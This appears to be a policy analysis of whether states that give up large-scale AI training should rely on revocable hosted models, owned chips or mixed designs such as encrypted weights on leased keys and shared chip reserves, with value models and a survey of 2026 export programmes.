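If the supplier alone decides when to punish the recipient, the recipient can't tell punishment from coercion. Scher and colleagues give the decision to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, and the council acts only if both members agree. Requiring both to agree protects an honest recipient that is on good terms with either power, but it also lets either power shield a friendly state that has cheated.

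A council's ruling wouldn't physically prevent a government from ordering a company to switch off its model. Where states can't disable each other's hardware, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason they keep an agreement. A supplier that cut off a loyal recipient would make other recipients doubt its promises. But Finke notes that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with those without it, which is uncertain. Poor countries with little to sell would have the weakest protection.

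### What is revocable access worth?

A simple model shows how much the risk of withdrawal should matter to the recipient. Let b be the yearly benefit of AI after costs, and p the yearly risk that the supplier withdraws access for good. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a benefit counts when it comes later. The chance that access survives for t years is e^(−pt), and discounting multiplies the benefit at that time by e^(−rt). Adding up all future benefits gives:

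value of hosted access = b/(r + p)

At a discount rate of 5%, access with no risk of withdrawal is worth 20b, or 20 times the yearly benefit. A 10% yearly risk lowers the value to 6.7b. Chips that provide the same benefit securely for T years, and then nothing, are worth:

value of chips = b(1 − e^(−rT))/r

For five years, that is about 4.4b. On these assumptions, the chips are the better choice only if p is above about 18%, which means a roughly 60% chance of losing hosted access within five years. A government should therefore insist on chips only if it expects to lose the hosted model before the chips wear out.

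The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Value of chips | Yearly withdrawal risk above which chips win |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4.4b | 18% |
| Chips last three years | 2.8b | 31% |
| Chips last eight years | 6.6b | 10% |
| Chips give 30% less benefit each year | 3.1b | 27% |
| Chips give 30% more benefit each year | 5.8b | 12% |
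| 5% yearly risk that inspectors shut the chips down for good | 3.9b | 20% |
| 50% chance of new chips every five years | 7.2b | 9% |
| 80% chance of new chips every five years | 11.7b | 3.5% |

A ministry with few engineers would probably get less from chips than from a hosted model. A ministry whose language is poorly served by hosted models might get more from chips, if it could fine-tune a better model itself. The useful life of chips is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues put it at a few years, but their estimate reflects a market in which better chips and larger models keep arriving. If a treaty stopped developers from training larger models, old chips would take longer to become outdated, and they might realistically stay useful for eight years if the hardware lasted.

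Owning chips doesn't remove political risk either. Under the same draft, members must switch off their monitored chips whenever inspectors can't confirm that nobody is misusing them. A state that follows the rules could therefore lose the use of its own chips if the inspectors' methods aren't good enough.

Renewal makes the biggest difference, but a supplier that would cut off a hosted model would probably also stop sending chips. Suppose each year brings a 10% risk of a permanent break in relations, which would end a hosted service at once but leave installed chips running. Chips with a new delivery every five years until the break are then worth 8.4b, compared with 6.7b for the hosted model. To match the chips, the hosted model would have to provide about a quarter more benefit each year after costs. It might well do so in a programme as small as the 500-worker pilot, where engineers' salaries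 exceed the price of a hosted model.

A fallback makes the choice between hosted access and chips matter less. Suppose a state that loses its hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, run by another company, that gives half the benefit. At a 10% yearly risk of losing the hosted model, this raises the value of starting with hosted access from 6.7b to 13.3b. A state whose chips have worn out can use the same fallback, which raises the value of starting with chips from 4.4b to 12.2b. The yearly risk must still exceed 18% for chips to be the better choice, but the wrong choice loses half as much value as it would without a fallback.

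The model treats every withdrawal as permanent, which exaggerates the danger of short disputes. A state that lost access for 18 days every year, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, would lose only about 5% of the benefit, unless the interruption came during an epidemic. No agreement of this kind exists, so a government cannot estimate p from experience and has to judge how well it will get on with its supplier. Governments with the most reason to fear a cutoff have the most to gain from chips, but suppliers are often least willing to trust those governments with chips.

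#### What would a state lose by cheating?

The same figures show how much leverage the supplier has over the recipient. A state that expects to keep hosted access forever would lose 20b if the supplier caught it cheating and cut it off. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected loss is 10b, so the threat should deter any breach worth less than that. But a state that already expects a 10% yearly risk of withdrawal has only 6.7b to lose, so the same threat deters only breaches worth less than 3.3b. Cutting off states that comply therefore weakens the threat against the others, because they come to see their own access as less secure.

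If the supplier delivers chips once and the recipient expects no more, the supplier has nothing to withdraw. If the recipient were certain of new chips every five years, it would have 15.6b to lose just after a delivery, which is still a strong deterrent. However, it wouldn't feel the loss until its current chips wore out, and a government facing an election next year might not care much about it.

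The supplier can also use this hold for coercion. A state with 20b to lose and no substitute might accept any demand that would set it back by less than that. A fallback worth half as much would reduce what it has to lose to 10b, which would make it harder to coerce but also weaken the deterrent against cheating. Making a cutoff less painful is therefore not enough to protect the recipient, and the agreement also needs a trustworthy way to establish who has cheated.

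### Does hosted access entrench dependence?

Advocates for poorer countries object that the bargain would turn a temporary gap in technology into a permanent one. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing can make recipients dependent, particularly if the United States and China use it to compete for influence. They point to similar promises in global health, where poorer countries supply genetic resources for research but usually don't receive a fair share of the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics.

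In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies the objection to hosted models. Gomes argues that cheap API access replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a foreign platform. A country can use such a service for years without learning to train a model or adapt one to its own institutions. Few countries have an alternative at home. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries, with almost half of those regions in China and the United States.

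A ban on training could make this worse over time. Engineers who can't practise large-scale training at home may move abroad or lose their skills. The state's fallback would then weaken, and the state would have more to lose from a cutoff in the tenth year than in the first. The arrangement could also seem unfair, because the supplier states would keep training models while forbidding others to do so. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could attract the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer in this respect, since its training limits also bind the United States and China.

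Those who put security first reply that a supplier can share far more if it can later withdraw the benefit. Suppliers will provide little if everything they provide might support a forbidden training run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad so that fewer countries want their own computing power for frontier AI. It also expects this to make the United States a more attractive partner, so the advice serves American commercial and political interests as well as security.

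The provider of a hosted model can also control how it is used, which a ban on training doesn't do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through use alone, but that more dangerous models would require controls on use as well as training. Gomes concedes that open weights lack this protection, and calls their equalising potential inseparable from their risks.

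But if the terms are too restrictive, states may seek access elsewhere. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes also thinks subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more users visible to auditors. That supports generous hosted access, though Gomes would rather distribute open-weight models widely and build safeguards into the hardware.

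For most states that agree to give up large-scale training, hosted access seems to suit the agreement better than hardware. It gives them useful services without the means to break the agreement, and at moderate levels of risk it is worth more to them than a single delivery of chips. The case is weaker for a state that expects a serious dispute with its supplier or has enough bargaining power to demand more. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could have that power because it is OpenAI's second-largest market, and that it could ask for both leading models and the means to develop its own. Smaller countries might get better terms by negotiating together.

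The length of the agreement also affects how dependent a recipient becomes. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration with a review every three years. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed period would give the recipient a date on which to ask for better terms, but the recipient would need to keep some engineers in practice until then. The draft treaty would allow this, because 16 H100s can train for about a week before they reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs the inspectors' approval.

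## Can a mixed arrangement protect both sides?

A state that relies on hosted access keeps only its prompts and test cases if it loses that access, but if it owns chips, it can train models on them even if its supplier objects. To avoid both outcomes, the supplier and the state can divide control, for example by putting the provider's model on the state's machines. The table compares four ways to divide control.

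| Design | What the provider can do alone | What the recipient can do alone | What the provider can audit | What survives a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run model in the country | Stop the model | Cut the power, bar the staff or seize the machines | Requests and answers, within the contract's limits | The building, the data and any chips the state owns |
| Encrypted weights on the recipient's hardware | Stop renewing the keys | Unplug the machines or run something else on them | Which software started, and any usage summary it sends | The model until its keys expire, then the chips |
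| Chips that several states govern together | Withhold new chips and support | Host: cut the power. Other members: leave | Chip-hours, if the members share the records | The installed chips and any downloaded models |
| Hosted access with a reserve | Close the account | Switch to the reserve | Hosted requests; the number of reserve chips, if inspectors can visit | The reserve chips and an open-weight model |

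### The provider's model in the state's building

A foreign company that ran its model in a Kigali data centre could keep nurses' notes in Rwanda. The company would still operate the filters and account limits, and could switch the model off as quickly as it could at home.

What the ministry has left after that depends on who owns the chips. If the ministry owns them, its engineers can erase the disks and load an open-weight model, but if the company does, the ministry is left with hardware that belongs to someone else. The contract should therefore specify who owns the chips and who holds the passwords and software needed to restart the machines. A supplier worried about the chips being used for training would prefer to keep both ownership and control of restarting, so the two sides would face the choice between models and chips again on a smaller scale.

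A local data centre is also exposed to local dangers such as war. Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain after war broke out in the Gulf, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* A ministry that also keeps a remote account can send its requests abroad if it loses the local data centre, provided its data law allows that in an emergency.

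### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

A provider could instead use confidential computing to give the ministry an encrypted copy of the model that the ministry's machines can run but its staff can't read.

The main processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the processor. The machine's administrator can start or stop a program in that area but sees only scrambled data. Nvidia's H100 chip extends the protection to AI work by blocking outside access to its own memory and encrypting the data that travels between the chip and the main processor. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, which is difficult to tap because it sits inside the chip's package.

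The provider then checks remotely which software is running. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, for each program it loads. The provider sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The provider verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program it approved. Because the random number is new each time, the ministry can't pass off old signed fingerprints as current ones.

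Finally, the provider releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. The signed report includes a public key that the protected program has just created. The provider encrypts the model's key with this public key, so only that program can unlock it. The program then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins answering nurses' questions.

The signed report proves only that a genuine chip had loaded the approved program. The program could still have flaws, the machine could be outside Kigali, and the ministry's other machines could be training a model. The provider also has to trust the chip manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge reports.

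The ministry has to trust the program with its patients' data, but it can check much of what it is told about the program. Its engineers could examine the source code, build the program themselves and compare their copy's fingerprint with that of the one supplied. They also control the network cable, so they could let out only one small status message a day. A 4-kilobyte message holds little more than one 500-word answer, so it could leak very little of the ministry's conversations. It could still include the number of tokens the model had processed and the number of requests its filter had refused. Unlike with a hosted service, the provider would know that its safeguards were running without reading the ministry's questions.

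#### An owner with a screwdriver

Chipmakers designed these protections mainly against dishonest administrators and other cloud customers, and largely don't promise that they will stop physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign the reports. They did this on machines with recent Intel and AMD protections, and could use the keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well.

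A state that owns the servers could do the same with more money and as much time as it liked. It could sign a false report, receive the model's key on an unprotected machine and keep the weights for good. Seals, cameras and inspections would make this riskier for the state. But a provider would probably still offer an older or smaller model that it could bear to lose under this arrangement.

Encrypting the model doesn't restrict what the chips can run either, so the ministry could shut down the approved program and start a training run. The provider would notice that the status messages had stopped, but wouldn't know what the chips were running instead. The best protection against this is to deliver few chips. Twenty-four H100s, which fill three servers, would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

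### When the provider stops renewing the keys

If the provider releases the key only at start-up, the model keeps running after a cutoff until someone restarts the machine or the power fails. A lease is more predictable because the approved program erases the key after a fixed time unless the provider renews the lease.

The timing of renewals matters as much as the length of the lease. If the provider renews a 30-day lease only when it runs out, a cutoff on a random day would leave the clinics 15 days on average, and an 18-day interruption like Fable 5's would stop them in 60 percent of cases. If the provider instead renews the lease every day, the clinics always have at least 29 days left and would keep working through an 18-day interruption.

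A long lease also protects a state that cheats, because it can keep using the model for weeks after its supplier finds out. The two sides could set leases of different lengths for different models, such as 60 days for one that handles triage and two days for one that finds weaknesses in computer systems. The state can rely on the notice only if the program has no hidden command that ends the lease early, which is another reason for the ministry to examine the source code.

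The program also needs a reliable clock, and the ministry controls the machine that normally supplies the time. The provider could limit tokens as well as days. The national health service in the earlier examples uses about 476 million tokens a day, so a 30-day lease could include 14 billion. Someone who froze the clock would still run out of tokens. The program would have to keep its count in tamper-resistant hardware, or the ministry could recover used tokens by restoring an earlier backup.

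When the lease ends, the weights become a useless encrypted file. The ministry can load an open-weight model onto the same chips, but it loses any fine-tuning it did on the encrypted model. The small tables that LoRA adds, for example, work only with the weights they were trained on.

### A pool of chips that several states govern

Small states could also buy computing power together. Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio has proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. One group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to distribute it, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). On the same panel, Alisson O'Beirne of the Canadian government argued that countries negotiate better together than alone. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf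 of OpenAI pointed out that everyone needs more computing power, not just poorer countries, so a joint buyer would still have to compete for scarce chips.

Joint ownership works in scientific computing. A European Union body owns the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and shares computing time on it with a consortium of countries that helped pay for it. But those countries depend on the American company AMD for replacement processors, and on Finland, which could cut the machine's power.

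The money offered to developing countries is still modest. Digital Watch reported that Canada's development research agency, in collaboration with Britain, committed $10 million to an "equal compute network". At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 380 chips for a year.

A pool can make chips cheaper, but it can also make dangerous training easier. A state with 500 H100s would need about 59 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If ten such states pooled their chips and one member could use all 5,000, it would need six days. The members would therefore have to limit how many chips a single job can use and let each other see the register of jobs. A supplier state could join as a member with access to that register but no power to stop the machines on its own. That would give the supplier some oversight and make the recipients less exposed to its domestic politics.

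A pool's membership can also affect its supply of chips. If an East African pool included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, heavy use by Congolese companies could put the pool's next delivery at risk under the American remote-access rule.

### Hosted access with a reserve

A state can also use the best hosted model every day and keep a few chips and an open-weight model for emergencies. This requires no new technology, and neither side has to trust sealed hardware.

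The reserve can be large enough to run clinics but far too small for large-scale training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts at most 16 H100s from monitoring. That many could handle about 97 percent of the questions in the national clinic service described earlier. Running without interruption, they would take five years to reach the draft's limit for training a new model, but only about six months to reach its lower limit for further training of an existing one. A supplier would therefore still want occasional visits, and would have to watch for distillation.

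A reserve that nobody uses may fail when the ministry needs it. The triage app could send one question in twenty to the reserve all year, which would keep the engineers in practice and show whether the reserve's answers are good enough. The ministry would also have to update the open-weight model from time to time, since it can't count on downloading a new one during a dispute.

This seems the best of the four designs today for a health ministry, and it gives up little quality in normal times. A state that also needs a strong model in reserve for cyber defence might add an encrypted one on a short lease, but the provider would then have to accept the risk of theft.

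### What governments can get in late 2026

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments build data centres and use its products in public services. Its largest project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced that month, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle operate it. It is an example of provider-run hosting inside the country, on a scale Rwanda could not approach.

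Most of the UAE cluster hasn't been built yet. In October, El Colombiano reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, which is a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the five-gigawatt campus around it. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Because of the war, the Emirates are replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story.

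Even the first phase gives the American government good reason to care who operates the site and controls its chips. If eight H100s draw 10 kilowatts, 200 megawatts could power about 160,000 of them, leaving out cooling, and they could perform 10^24 operations in less than five hours. According to Holland & Knight, the government's November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless only preapproved companies take part.

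The Emirates have unusual influence over their provider. In November, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company that needs a government's money has a reason to keep serving it, though Washington could still order it to stop. Qatar may be in a similar position. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that allows the export of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but permission to sell chips doesn't mean that a data centre is operating.

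#### The American AI Exports Program

Washington now also offers packages to less wealthy countries. Through the American AI Exports Program, which the administration has renamed the American SI Exports Program, groups of companies offer hardware, data tools, models, security and applications together. The program is officially meant, in part, to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to the International Trade Administration. Each group's lead company must be incorporated in the United States and must not be controlled by "countries of concern", the South China Morning Post reported.

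In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies, from 78 applications. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the groups get faster export reviews and help with federal financing. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection doesn't bring an export contract. What buyers will receive won't be clear until contracts are signed.

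Control will differ from package to package. Salesforce offers its own and other companies' models on its cloud, which runs on American infrastructure, so its customers would have hosted access with the usual risks. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals that include only some of the layers. A ministry could therefore ask for a hosted model and a small reserve of chips in one contract. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want Washington to treat the programme as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That might bring poorer countries better offers, but it would also tie the offers more closely to American foreign policy.

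#### Disconnected clouds

Large cloud companies sell the closest commercial product to a model on the state's own terms. Since August 2025, Google has sold its Gemini models on an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which runs in the customer's building with no connection to Google or the internet. Its first customers included Singaporean government agencies, and NATO's communications agency ordered the air-gapped cloud in November 2025. Microsoft sells a disconnected version of its Azure cloud and announced in February 2026 that it would support large AI models there.

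Google can't read questions or switch off a model on a machine that never connects to its network. If Washington ordered Google to stop serving a customer, it would have to withhold updates, repairs and new licences, and the service would decline slowly, much as owned chips do. The customer still can't take the weights elsewhere. These products suit intelligence agencies and armed forces with large budgets, whose governments Google has little reason to distrust. They show that a provider will place a valuable closed model outside its own buildings, but not that it would do so for a state it suspects of wanting to steal the weights.

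| Programme | Status in late 2026 | Who controls the chips | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts almost finished in October | G42 builds the site; OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it | OpenAI |
| American AI Exports Program | 33 packages on offer | Depends on the package | Depends on the package; the provider if hosted |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | On sale with Gemini since August 2025 | The customer, or an operator it chooses | Google licenses it; the customer can keep it running |

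### China's draft controls on deployed models

A state that uses a Chinese supplier may soon find it easier to get hosted access than a model on its own machines. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of six AI technologies and requiring export licences for 17 others.

The draft would restrict the weights and other core technology of a large model if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four had more than 2 trillion weights. The top-ten test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and different rankings often disagree.

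The treatment of a restricted model depends on how the company delivers it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, compares four ways of delivering one.

| Delivery of a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls on large models |
| Weights for a foreign customer to run | Needs an export licence |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can qualify for automatic licensing |
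| Lightweight version on phones and other devices | Outside the controls, though the definition is unclear |

A Chinese company could thus sell the Rwandan ministry API access without a licence but would need one to install the same model on the ministry's servers. This favours access that the supplier can withdraw. It also contrasts with American policy. The June order stopped foreigners from using two models at all, while the November rule removed an unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight.

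Open-weight models remain a partial exception. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, so a state can keep the Chinese models it has downloaded, and new open releases could get automatic licences. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A recipient might therefore gain access to weights by joining this Chinese-led organization.

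Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the proposed licences on 20 November, when they were still a draft. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies had already taken effect on 16 October, and it covers exports that had begun but not finished. If a ministry's contract includes yearly model updates, the Chinese company may have to register the next one. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So registration hasn't stopped exports, but it gives Beijing a list of who receives which models.

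### Who could enforce a promise of access?

Recipients would like a supplier state to guarantee access in advance. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* is a 2026 paper by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues for the T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7. It calls on the G7 to provide "enforceable guarantees" through binding access rights, continuity clauses and shared infrastructure. A continuity clause might require six months' notice before a cutoff, or oblige the provider to help the customer move to another model. The paper doesn't name a court or agency that would enforce these rights. The G7 is also an awkward guarantor because the United States is a member and reportedly gave the other members no exemption in June.

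A contract clause protects the ministry reasonably well against the provider's own decisions. If the provider closed the ministry's account to please a competitor, a court or arbitrator could award damages. But such contracts usually excuse a company that stops service because the law requires it, and no clause can oblige an American company to break an American export order.

The ministry would find it even harder to act against the supplier state. American law exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies, and Rwandan courts would normally have to respect a foreign government's immunity. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. At the World Trade Organization, a supplier could invoke the national security exception. When a panel ruled in 2022 that this exception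 didn't justify American steel tariffs, the United States rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs.

Nuclear fuel offers a precedent for a broken guarantee, in which a second supplier helped the buyer more than the original agreement did. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with enriched uranium for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required stricter inspections, and the United States stopped the deliveries. India considered this a breach of the agreement, but no court made the United States resume them. The dispute eased in 1982, when France agreed to supply the fuel instead.

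States could make a guarantee more credible by arranging for it to work without the supplier's cooperation. If the ministry already has an encrypted model, the provider could split its renewal key among three custodians in different countries, so that any two can renew the lease. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. The custodians would send their points to the approved program, which would combine them inside protected memory so that the ministry never saw the key.

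If Washington ordered the provider to stop renewing, two custodians outside the United States could keep the clinics running. They could also refuse to do so if an agreed body found that the ministry had broken its promise not to train. The supplier would have to accept this before any dispute began, giving up the quick cutoff that makes hosted access attractive to it. It might agree to this for a triage model, but it is unlikely to for a model that can break into computer systems.

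A shared reserve would be easier to set up. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An AI equivalent could hold chips and open-weight models, and lend computing time to a state that lost access despite keeping its promises. If a country of Rwanda's size needs 17 chips, a reserve of 758 H100s could support 44 such countries at once. The same chips could train a forbidden model, so the reserve would need its own inspectors. It would also have to buy the chips before a dispute, because a supplier state that had just cut off a recipient might refuse to sell them.
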